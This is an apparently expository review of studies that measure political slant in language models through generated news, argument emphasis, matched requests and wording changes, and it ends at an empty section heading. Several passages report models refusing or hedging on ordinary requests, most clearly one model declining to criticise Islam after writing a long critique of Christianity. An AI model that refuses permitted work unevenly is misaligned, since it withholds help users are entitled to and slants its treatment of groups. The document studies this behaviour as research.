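Researchers can control for the effect of events by comparing articles about the same news. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-World and Generated News Articles* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024), an early study of generated news, used human journalism as the comparison. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) also compares how people and several families of models frame news. If a person and a model start from the same event, the event can't explain the differences between their articles, though the human article is hardly a neutral standard.

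### Headlines in five Pakistani languages

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, adapted the method of Bang and colleagues to Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. They gave the Political Compass Test to 13 models and had four of them, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, write headlines. DeepSeek was the only open-weight model of the four. The eleven topics included blasphemy laws, language policy and the rights of religious minorities. For each topic in each language, each model wrote 1,000 headlines in favor and 1,000 against, about 440,000 in total.

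The researchers assigned the side, so these headlines show that a model's tone follows instructions, but not which side it would choose. DeepSeek's sentiment was 35% positive when it wrote in favour and 26% negative when it wrote against. The two nearly cancel out when averaged, which is why the overall scores of all four models fell between +0.03 and +0.08 and are of little use for measuring slant.

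Nadeem and colleagues also chart the four models' positions on the topics, so it is possible to set position beside sentiment.

| Topic | Positions of the four models | Sentiment of headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Education | All in favour | Positive |
| Language policy | All in favour except Gemini | Positive |
| Blasphemy laws | Mostly against | Negative |
| Death penalty | Mostly against | Negative |
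| Abortion rights | All in favour except DeepSeek, which was neutral | Negative in DeepSeek's Urdu headlines |
| Religious minorities' rights | All in favour | Strongly negative in one analysis, mostly positive in another |

Tone and position agree on the first four topics, but they can differ, as headlines about minority rights show. A headline about a mob attacking a church is grim, but it may also be a strong argument for protecting Christians. Sentiment scores would differ for the attackers, the victims and the law. Nadeem and colleagues describe the sentiment on this topic in contradictory ways, perhaps because their analyses measured different things.

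The paper also compares the models' emphasis with their scores on the Political Compass Test. On minority rights, the models with more authoritarian scores mentioned state institutions such as the Supreme Court, while the more libertarian ones mentioned a wider range of groups and regions. With only four models, this could easily be a coincidence, and the scores are not very stable. The paper describes DeepSeek as consistently left-libertarian, but its own figures place DeepSeek there only in Urdu and Punjabi. DeepSeek scored slightly authoritarian in Pashto and Balochi, and slightly right of centre on economics in Sindhi. All of these scores are within about two points of zero on a scale from −10 to 10.

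Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that their tools for detecting sentiment and names were trained mainly on English and may miss local expressions. The study is weak evidence about whether tone and position agree.

### Rating the news and rewriting it

Kennedy and colleagues tested whether models that detect slant in people's writing reproduce it in their own. In the rating task, nine models labelled 12,000 American news articles as left, center or right. The articles came from a collection with AllSides labels and were evenly divided among the three categories, so guessing would label a third of them correctly.

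The models did not do much better than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best, with 48.0%, and GPT-5 had 47.5%. Among the open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B had 40.8%, Qwen 3 14B 39.6%, DeepSeek V3.2 37.3%, Phi 4 mini 35.4% and Ministral 3 14B 33.5%, which is no better than chance. Most models chose "center" too often, but Llama 3.1 instead tended to place articles further right than their labels did, which Kennedy and colleagues interpret as a left-wing bias.

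The models then summarised another 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens each. They wrote four summaries of every article, one meant to be faithful to it and three meant to sound left-wing, centrist and right-wing. Gemini 3 Pro labelled all the results. The table gives the share of summaries that it placed on the side the prompt asked for.

| Model | Weights | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
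| Grok 4 | closed | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | closed | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | public | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | public | 72.4% | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 4 mini, Qwen 3 14B | public | 11.8–24.9% | 89.4–91.3% | 6.8–9.9% |

Every model was worse at writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones. When a summary missed its intended slant, Gemini usually labelled it centrist and rarely placed it on the opposite side. For the smaller open-weight models, at most 17% of the summaries meant to lean right were labelled right-leaning.

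Kennedy and colleagues group DeepSeek V3.2 with the closed models, but its weights are public. It did almost twice as well as Ministral on the right-leaning summaries, so public weights alone don't explain the weaker results of the other open-weight models. Those models have 14 billion parameters or fewer and were compared with some of the strongest systems available. They may simply be worse at following an instruction to change an article's slant while keeping its facts.

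Models that were good at rating the slant of articles were not necessarily good at writing with a requested slant. Ministral rated articles no better than chance but was the best of the small models at slanting its summaries. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 were the best open-weight raters, but fewer than one in ten of the summaries they were asked to slant right actually leaned right. Claude was the best rater overall but was less effective than Grok at producing the requested slant. A developer therefore can't find out whether a model slants the news by testing whether it recognises slant.

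The summaries may be less centrist than they appear, because the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, may have missed the slant in some that it rated as centrist. In the rating task, its agreement with the AllSides labels was only 0.205, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and like the other closed models it chose "center" too often. It can recognise right-wing writing when the slant is strong, as Grok's 83.4% shows, so the poor results of the small models are probably real. The gap between left and right is less certain, because a judge that tends to rate right-wing text as centrist would produce the same pattern.

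Gemini's label for the faithful summaries matched the source article's label only about 40% of the time. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this is because most news articles are less slanted than a summary written to be partisan. To tell whether the summaries actually lost slant, researchers would need to have the same judge label each original article and its summary, and count how often the label changed.

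Using one judge for every model at least makes the comparison fair. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) instead had eight models judge their own writing. Each model was instructed to write articles with a set preference, such as "Democratic", and later assessed them using a prompt that omitted this instruction. The models favoured Democratic positions over Republican ones in these articles. On economic subjects, the Chinese models favoured socialist positions over capitalist ones, while the Western models showed no consistent pattern. Because each model judged its own work, it is hard to tell whether these results reflect slant in the articles or in the judging.

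Kennedy and colleagues promise in their introduction to analyze the words behind these shifts, citing the weighted log-odds method of Monroe and colleagues, but their paper reports no results from this analysis. It could have shown whether a model asked for a right-leaning summary changes "undocumented" to "illegal", picks different facts from the article, or adds a conclusion. The labels left, center and right don't distinguish between these changes. The summaries are well suited to this analysis because comparing four versions of the same article would keep the topic fixed.

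### Articles built from interviews

Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, found a push away from the centre. They tested seven models, five of them open-weight, on 31 political topics. They first had each model choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement 1,116 times. Then they gave each model ten short interview statements on a topic and asked for a news article. The mix ranged from one left-leaning speaker and nine right-leaning ones to the reverse. GPT-4o labelled the 10,850 articles by their headlines, quotations and narrative.

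| Model | Weights | Chose the left-leaning statement | Neutral articles from five speakers on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | public | 97% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | public | 95% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | public | 93% | 6.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | public | 73% | 23.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | public | 49% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 98% | 6.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | 92% | 16.5% |

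Neutral articles were rare even when the speakers were evenly divided, but the prompt told each model that it was a journalist with no obligation to be neutral and could take any position. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt did not cause the bias, because the articles were not split evenly between left, neutral and right and the split differed between models. But a prompt that invites a journalist to take sides can produce both patterns, by reducing the number of neutral articles from every model by different amounts. The small share of neutral articles therefore doesn't show how these models write news without this permission.

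The models leaned left less in their articles than in their choices between statements, probably because the articles tended to follow what most speakers in the interviews had said. GPT-4o chose the left-leaning statement 98% of the time, but 47% of its articles leaned right. The distilled DeepSeek model's articles were closer to its stated preference, with 62% leaning left.

Yoo and Shin also compared articles that the models wrote from material mostly from one side. They took the share of left-leaning articles when left-leaning speakers were in the minority and subtracted the share of right-leaning articles when right-leaning speakers were in the minority. A positive result means that articles leaned towards the minority's side more often when the minority was left-leaning. DeepSeek's figure was 0.254. Mistral Small, which had shown no preference between the statements, had a small but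 statistically significant figure of 0.071. The two Qwen models had chosen the left-leaning statement more than nine times out of ten, but their figures were not significantly different from zero.

In this sample, a model that almost always preferred left-leaning statements could show no lean in a test of its articles, while one with balanced preferences could still write articles that leaned slightly. Mistral Small's preferences were also the least stable when the statements were reworded, so its 49% may be an average of inconsistent answers rather than a settled balance. Either way, it wrote few neutral articles, which matters more to someone who reads only one.

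The altered quotations were a worse problem than the slant of the articles. Although the models were instructed not to distort what anyone had said, 33–38% of quotations had a speaker from one side expressing the other side's view. A model handling ten names might accidentally attribute one person's opinion to another, but such mistakes should run about equally in both directions. They nearly did for GPT-4o, with 52% of the altered quotations moving from right to left. For the distilled DeepSeek model the figure was 67%, which is hard to explain as confusion.

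GPT-4o identified these altered quotations, and it agreed almost perfectly with two human raters in a check of 150 articles. One model wrote all 150, and all were about immigration, so GPT-4o's accuracy on the other topics is less certain. An altered quotation may contain no partisan phrase, and a reader would need the original interview to notice the change.

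## Argument emphasis and matched requests about opposing sides

An answer can take no side and still be slanted, as Answer E in the earlier immigration example was. Researchers can detect this slant by comparing an answer with a list of the arguments it could have used. They can also give a model the same request twice, once about a left-coded subject and once about its right-coded counterpart, and compare the answers. Both methods have found uneven treatment in every open-weight model tested. But someone has to decide which arguments or subjects deserve equal treatment, and another language model usually does the scoring.

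### Comparing answers with a list of arguments

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, used a list of 243 arguments that a professional debater had already written on 28 debate topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, ban homeschooling or subsidise journalism. Each topic had up to seven arguments on each side. Eight models answered a neutral question on each topic five times at each of six length settings: at most 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, and no limit. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused some questions about prostitution or choosing a baby's sex, which left 6,645 responses.

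An LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) labeled each argument on the list as asserted in the response, raised only to be dismissed, or left out. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used these labels and some word counts to calculate five measures of emphasis.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of the listed arguments that a response asserts |
| Priority | Whether the model keeps an argument as the word limit shrinks |
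| Elaboration | How many of the response's words go to each argument |
| Position | Which side the first argument supports |
| Assertion asymmetry | How the split of words between the sides changes when dismissed arguments no longer count |

Priority uses only the four shortest word limits. An argument is "core" if the model asserts it in at least three of its five runs at every limit, and "contextual" if it meets that threshold at only some limits. It is "marginal" if it appears but never that often, and "absent" if it never appears. These tiers score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. For example, an argument that appears in five runs at 200 words, four at 150, three at 100 and one at 50 is contextual, because it misses the three-run threshold at 50 words.

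Even with 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average. For each model, only 13.4% to 22.2% of the arguments were core. These shares partly reflect chance, since models whose choice of arguments varied more between runs had fewer core arguments.

### How words are credited to an argument

To measure elaboration, the judge first separates sentences that argue a point from those that give the response's own verdict or merely organise the text. It then assigns the words of the arguing sentences to the arguments they express. Words that serve several arguments at once are divided equally among them. The number of words credited to an argument is therefore

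S = own words + Σ (length of shared passage / number of arguments sharing it)

The invented 15-word sentence "Subsidies could save local newspapers and improve reporting, but might give politicians influence over coverage" makes three claims. "Subsidies" is the subject of all three, so it counts as a third of a word toward each.

| Argument | Side | Own words | Share of "subsidies" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
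| Subsidies keep journalism viable | left | 3 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Subsidies improve its quality | left | 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Government money threatens its independence | right | 5 | 0.33 | 5.33 |

The sentence leans left on coverage, with two left-wing arguments and one right-wing argument, but its word count is almost even, at 5.67 words for the left and 5.33 for the right. The two measures of emphasis can therefore give different results for the same sentence. The word count assigns the remaining words ("could", "and", "but" and "might") to neither side, so it would not detect a model hedging only one side's arguments.

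### A lean in every model

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed 19 of the topics on a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian and nine on an economic scale from left to right, with two topics on both and two on neither. On each scale they calculated a tilt, which is positive when the libertarian or left-wing arguments get more weight. They describe it as an average, but figures as high as theirs make sense only as a share of the total:

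tilt = (weight of one side − weight of the other) / (weight of both)

On this reading, a tilt of 0.3 means a split of 65% to 35%. The list contains slightly more libertarian and left-wing arguments, so a model that treated every argument alike would score 0.040 on the social scale and 0.063 on the economic one. The table shows how far each model scored above this baseline.

| Model | Weights | Economic coverage | Priority: social / economic | Elaboration: social / economic |
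|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | public | 0.179 | 0.230 / 0.159 | 0.141 / 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | public | 0.181 | 0.272 / 0.146 | 0.161 / 0.254 |
| GLM-5.2 | public | 0.121 | 0.274 / 0.099 | 0.198 / 0.202 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | closed | 0.167 | 0.251 / 0.174 | 0.254 / 0.278 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 0.075 | 0.202 / 0.055 | 0.113 / 0.191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 0.102 | 0.322 / 0.116 | 0.175 / 0.314 |
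| GPT-4o | closed | 0.162 | 0.305 / 0.157 | 0.276 / 0.373 |
| Grok 4 | closed | −0.048 | 0.261 / 0.026 | 0.185 / 0.098 |

Every model leaned libertarian and left on coverage, priority and elaboration. The only score below the baseline was Grok 4's economic coverage, which was still slightly left of zero.

The table lists Qwen3.7-Plus as closed, although Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan count it among four open-weight models. The Decoder reports that it is proprietary and has no open weights, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* says Alibaba has kept the weights of its top models closed since late 2025. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan may have misclassified the model because they accessed it through an outside company rather than Alibaba. But an outside company can host a model whose weights aren't public, as Fireworks AI does with this one under a licence from Alibaba.

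The three open-weight models don't stand out as a group. They average 0.16 above the baseline on economic coverage, compared with 0.09 for the five closed models, but on social elaboration they average 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the closed models.

The measures rank the models similarly but not identically. Rank correlations between coverage, priority and elaboration run from 0.48 to 0.81, where 1 means the same order. With eight models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. Coverage and priority, which come from the same short answers, correlate most strongly. If three measures of emphasis can differ on which model leans most, a count of partisan phrases could easily produce another order.

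### What else could produce the lean

The social result is the stronger of the two. On average, 62.5% of responses opened with a libertarian argument. Responses dismissed their opening argument 9.6% of the time when it was authoritarian and 2.0% of the time when it was libertarian. All eight models' assertion asymmetries also favoured the libertarian side. However, the rights to own guns and to teach children at home both count as libertarian here, and American conservatives are usually keener on them, so "libertarian" doesn't mean left-wing.

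The wording of the questions may explain the economic result, a possibility Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan don't discuss. In six of the nine economic topics, the proposal in the question is the left-wing side, as in "Should we subsidize journalism?" A model that always began with the case for the proposal would open on the left 67% of the time. The models did so 57.3% of the time, so a tendency to begin that way could account for the figure by itself. Models might also give more attention to reasons for a proposal than to objections, which could inflate coverage and elaboration. Scoring the three topics with a right-wing proposal separately (austerity, libertarianism and ending affirmative action) would help check this, even with so few topics. The social scale is nearly balanced, with ten libertarian proposals and nine authoritarian ones, so question wording can't explain much of the social lean.

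The models showed similar tilts when rerun, though Grok 4's economic tilt was uncertain because it was close to the baseline. The reruns didn't test whether other topics would give the same result, and three of the nine economic topics are about subsidies for journalism, space exploration and vocational education.

The results also include answers that take a side. The models spent between 10.2% and 23.0% of their words on verdicts and recommendations, with Kimi K3 at 22.6%, GLM-5.2 at 18.1% and Gemma 4 at 15.1%. An answer that recommends abolishing the death penalty can be expected to give more space to the reasons for doing so. Since the annotations are public, researchers could separate the two cases by rescoring only the answers without a verdict.

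A harder objection is that arguments differ in strength. The list includes the claims that the death penalty saves the state money and that it wastes resources. These can't both be true of the same system, so a model that asserts them equally often will be wrong about one of them. The list also has "Women cannot overcome physical/emotional/mental barriers" as an argument against women in combat. A model that leaves this out scores as more libertarian, but it may do so only because it classifies the claim as false. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan accept that they measure emphasis and not whether the emphasised arguments are sound.

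### The same request about opposing subjects

Phan and colleagues compared each model's responses about opposing subjects, so they didn't need a list of arguments. They drew up 50 pairs of subjects, including gun control and Second Amendment rights, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce. In separate requests, they asked each model to say how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is. They used five templates, including one that begins "Tell me how" and another that begins "Argue that", which made 1,000 pairs of requests per model.

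In Phan and colleagues' main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a 497-word critique of Christianity under ten headings. When they made the same request about Islam, the model declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered to criticise particular doctrines or movements instead. The researchers call this kind of difference covert political bias.

They sort the ways it can appear into 38 techniques in seven categories.

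| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Reporting a policy's costs but not its benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Burying a fact in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | "The regime" instead of "the government" |
| Agency and causality | 7 | "Mistakes were made", without saying by whom |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | "Experts agree", with no experts named |
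| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering criticism of one side by criticising the other |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Asking only one side for evidence |

An LLM judge uses this list to compare the two answers in each pair and rates the difference as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The average rating, expressed as a percentage, is called Sentiment Consistency, and a higher score means more even treatment. The name is misleading, because the score also covers vocabulary, emphasis and the quality of the reasoning. Because it combines these into one number, it can't show whether a model's word choice is slanted. Even the choice between "death tax" and "inheritance tax" falls under framing and emphasis rather than language.

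A second score, Helpfulness Consistency, measures whether each answer did what the user asked. Refusals, heavy hedging and unrequested lectures lower it. This name is misleading too, because the judge scores each answer separately and the researchers average the results. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get 50%, the same as a model that gave each side half the help it requested.

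| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of the models that Phan and colleagues hadn't trained. Scores depended heavily on how the request was worded. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Sentiment Consistency was 17.5% for "Tell me how good" (or bad, right or wrong) a subject is, and 45.2% for "Argue that" it is. Across wordings, Mistral Medium 3.5's score ranged from 12.8% to 52.8%. The trained Qwen model's score varied less, from 52.2% to 67.2%.

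### Why one score is not enough

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on scores for even rhetoric and helpfulness at the same time, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to favour those that earn the highest reward. They argue that training on even rhetoric alone would reward a model for hedging everything, while training on helpfulness alone would reward it for arguing whatever the user asked for with as much spin as possible.

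The training used about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or figure is, and the reward depended on how helpful the answer was. The other half asked the model to "tell me about" a controversial topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two sample answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A judge rated where Qwen's answer fell between the two. The answer earned 4 points if it was balanced, 2 if it leaned somewhat to one side and 1 if it was as slanted as a sample. The researchers multiplied this score by 3 if the answer had substance and reached a real conclusion, by 1 if it had some substance but avoided a conclusion, and by 0 if it was empty or broken.

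A balanced answer with a real conclusion therefore earned 12 points, a somewhat slanted one earned 6, and a balanced answer with no clear conclusion earned only 4. This scoring discourages evasion, but it also builds in a view of what a good political answer looks like. The format that did best in Stray and colleagues' study, one short paragraph for each side, would often earn just 4 points under this scoring.

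The best evidence for the trade-off comes from a test in which Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its own website. They supplied these as a system prompt, which a model receives before the user's request. The instructions made the model more cautious with everyone. Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average hardly changed.

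One of the two scores can rise while the other falls, but this doesn't show that word choice and position are separable, because neither score measures word choice alone or the side a model takes when the user leaves the choice open. Phan and colleagues also tested positions by having the models choose between pairs of US policy proposals. They placed the models on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Consistency training moved Qwen3-14B from −8.1 to −5.0, although the training didn't involve choosing policies. Training for even treatment can apparently shift stated preferences too, perhaps because the sample answers differ in substance as much as in style.

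A model can have fairly central policy preferences and still treat matched subjects unevenly. Grok 4.3 was at +3.0, closer to zero than any other model on the scale, but its Sentiment Consistency was only 25.2%, the lowest of the leading models in the main comparison. The scale is rough because Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians' choices and the position of zero depends on which politicians the scale includes.

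### False equivalence

Matched requests are a fair test only if the paired subjects are comparable. Some of the 50 pairs look reasonable, such as MSNBC and Fox News. Others are more doubtful, such as empathy and logic, or Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel. "Black Lives Matter" is a movement with organisations, protests and a record to criticise, while "All Lives Matter" is mainly a slogan used in reply. Veganism and the carnivore diet may not have equally good evidence behind them.

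If one subject deserves more criticism than the other, accurate answers to "Tell me how bad this is" will differ. A judge could mistake that difference for bias, so even a perfectly fair writer might not reach 100%, and nobody knows how high such a writer would score. A model that learned to make every pair of answers match could end up treating unequal arguments as equal. This is false balance, which is on Phan and colleagues' own list of techniques.

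Qwen3-14B scored 20.9% before training and 61.5% afterwards on the same pairs, so unequal pairs can't explain the improvement. But the improvement may combine less slant on pairs whose subjects are comparable with less accuracy on pairs whose subjects aren't. Phan and colleagues write that their method doesn't change consensus positions. Checking the facts in the trained model's answers to the most unequal pairs would test whether training reduced accuracy.

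Another set of paired requests, designed by different researchers with different templates, checks whether a model helps both sides of a dispute or declines both. The trained model scored 98%, up from 82% before training, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. The trained model's score is reassuring about helpfulness but provides little evidence about false equivalence in its rhetoric.

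Control pairs would help interpret the scores. Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders are both associated with the left, so any difference between two answers about them can't be a bias towards the left or the right. If such pairs scored 70%, a score of 61.5% on opposing pairs would look quite good.

### Changing only the names

Researchers can avoid the problem by using international conflicts, where they can swap two countries and keep every other fact the same. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 5,600 pairs of invented incidents. In one pair, the first incident has Russian forces bombing an apartment building and killing 106 Ukrainian civilians, and the second swaps the two countries. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or argue for the attacker or the target.

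An LLM judge scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: loaded wording and tone, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards and the assignment of blame. This separates wording from judgement, unlike Phan and colleagues' single score. The study also has the controls that their test lacks, namely invented countries and real ones without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

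The controls were essential because even pairs with little or no political content had total scores of 2.23 to 3.75 out of 15. Rewording the first sentence of a prompt also changed the answers. Countries in conflict or tension still produced larger differences than the control pairs in all seven models, by between 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B and 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B.

Depth of argument differed most in absolute terms, but it differed nearly as much in the controls (1.18 against 1.00). The difference in wording rose most over the controls in six of the seven models, by 0.31 points on average, followed by blame (0.25) and severity (0.24). When neither answer refused or disputed the scenario, correlations between the five dimensions ranged from 0.06 to 0.49, so uneven wording was a poor guide to uneven judgement in the same pair of answers. The correlations must be weak partly because a judge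 using a four-point scale will make errors.

Even when the facts are identical, one version of an incident may fit what a model has learned about the real countries better than the other. Qwen3.5 122B disputed the scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the conflict pairs. Excluding the pairs where it disputed a scenario lowered its score for countries in conflict or tension from 4.96 to 3.27. Abboud and colleagues note that such a correction may be accurate given what the model has learned, though a user who asks about one country still gets a different analysis from a user who asks about the other. The study concerns conflicts between countries, so its low correlations may not apply to the political left and right.

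### How far to trust LLM judges

All three studies rely on LLM judges, which may have political leanings of their own. How much those leanings matter depends on what the judge has to decide. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked their judge only whether a response asserted, dismissed or omitted a given argument. On 200 examples, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.90 and 0.89, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. The annotators and the judge both had the most trouble telling dismissed arguments from asserted ones, so the results on dismissal are less certain than those on coverage. The check on word credits was weaker because the annotators approved or rejected the judge's work instead of doing the task themselves.

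Deciding how far a text leans is harder. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had three people rate 100 responses on a seven-point scale from left to right. The average rating from three LLM judges correlated with the human average at 0.626. The researchers deliberately chose the kind of response on which the judges agreed least, so the correlation might be higher for ordinary texts. Even so, judges with a correlation of that size can misrate many individual texts.

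Using several judges doesn't necessarily cancel out a shared lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen to span the political range its researchers had seen among models, and they agreed closely, at 0.84 to 0.91. But they gave a text meant to be balanced a score of +15.5, compared with +50.1 for a clearly left-wing text and −62.3 for a clearly right-wing one. That is only one text, and it may really have leaned left. If the judges were wrong instead, a text they scored as zero would lean somewhat right. The same error in Phan and colleagues' training judge would have pushed Qwen past the real midpoint.

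As a precaution, Phan and colleagues trained with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and tested with GPT-5.5, then repeated the scoring with Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The trained Qwen model had the highest average under all four judges, although its Sentiment Consistency ranged from 61.5% with GPT-5.5 to 45.2% with DeepSeek. The ranking of models was only roughly stable across judges, although Phan and colleagues write that it holds. Among six leading models, GPT-5.5 ranked third for Sentiment Consistency when it judged itself (38.0%) and last when Gemini was the judge (26.8%). A difference of a few points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 therefore means very little.

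They also checked the sample answers that defined left and right in training. Another judge found that 97.6% of Gemini's pairs differed enough to be useful, against 44.6% of GPT-5.5's, so they used Gemini's. They acknowledge that they haven't tried samples written and labelled by people. The model's standard for balance therefore comes entirely from other language models.

Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, a check that isn't possible with pairs like Obama and Reagan. Its scores barely changed, so they weren't based on the names themselves. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher but ranked the models in nearly the same order. Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' results. On the half chosen at random, Claude's agreement with them was 0.69, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.81. On all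 50, which included pairs picked because they were especially contentious, those figures fell to 0.50 and 0.75.

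## Experiments that change the political wording of a question

Phrase counts and stance labels can show that a model's vocabulary and positions lean the same way, but not whether words affect positions. Researchers can test part of this by asking a model the same question twice, changing only a politically loaded term, and checking whether its position changes. In the main study of this kind, all ten models moved towards the side whose terms the question used, and the open-weight ones quite often changed sides. These experiments change the user's words, so they don't show how a model's own vocabulary relates to its positions.

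### One question in two vocabularies

The questions below are invented, but Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues give the same two terms as a pair in *Framing the Narrative*.

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| Left-coded | Should undocumented migrants be able to apply for legal status? |
| Right-coded | Should illegal immigrants be able to apply for legal status? |

Both questions concern the same policy, so if a model answers yes to the first and no to the second, the change of term probably caused the different answers. The researcher still has to repeat each question to rule out random variation.

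Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built a dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covering ten contentious topics, including immigration, abortion, healthcare and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics applied in only one or two of the countries, which left 23 combinations of topic and country. Each combination had five pairs of questions in each answer format, and every question was run five times. The researchers used a language model to generate the rival terms, then reviewed them. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, so they could not choose a favourable test afterwards.

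The models answered in two formats. In one, they rated a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the other, they wrote up to 50 words, three LLM judges scored the position on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the median score. Higher scores always mean more support for what the researchers call the pro side, which is broadly the liberal one.

A second experiment changed the premise of a question instead of its terms. One premise was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart was that immigration lowers wages and takes American jobs. In a third experiment, the models answered ordinary survey questions after reading a short description of the user.

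### How far the answers moved

The table shows how much higher each model scored with pro-side wording than with anti-side wording.

| Model | Weights | Terms: multiple choice | Terms: free text | Premises: multiple choice | Premises: free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | public | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | public | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | public | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
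| Command A | public | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| Mistral Large | public | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 2.21 |
| Falcon 3 10B | public | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.69 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | public | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | closed | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

Across all ten models and both formats, changing the terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points and changing the premise moved it by 1.14. For the seven open-weight models alone, the figures were 0.88 and 1.22. Every effect of changing the terms remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for similarities between questions on the same topic.

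They had predicted larger effects in free text, but in nine of the ten models, changing the terminology shifted multiple-choice answers more. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary users, who rarely ask a chatbot to pick a number from one to five. It also shows that the terminology effect isn't just a product of the LLM judges, since multiple-choice answers don't need a judge. In free text, a judge might rate an answer that repeats "the Kiev regime" as pro-Russian whatever it recommends, and the three judges (Gemma 3, Llama 4 Scout and Command A) were also among the tested models.

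In the open-weight models, changing the terms put the two answers on opposite sides of the midpoint in 16.9% of pairs, the average of 24.0% in multiple choice and 9.8% in free text. The free-text figure varies with the judge, from 7.8% when Command A is the only judge to 20.5% when Llama 4 Scout is. Random variation can't explain most of these reversals, because it would produce them in both directions. In free text, at most 1% of pairs reversed opposite to the predicted direction, whichever judge scored them.

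The closed models changed sides in only 4.2% of pairs, but their rates varied widely. GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, close to the open-weight average, while Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. With only three closed models, the gap between closed and open-weight models reflects those two low rates more than any effect of public weights. Age alone doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B, both from 2026, had the largest and smallest terminology effects in the open-weight group.

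The effect of terminology varied more by topic than by country. In the multiple-choice format, the average effect was 0.91 in Australia, 0.95 in the United Kingdom and 0.97 in the United States. Across both formats, it ranged from 0.28 on immigration, the topic with the best-known rival terms, to 1.01 on gun control and 1.10 on Gaza.

### Why the premise results are harder to interpret

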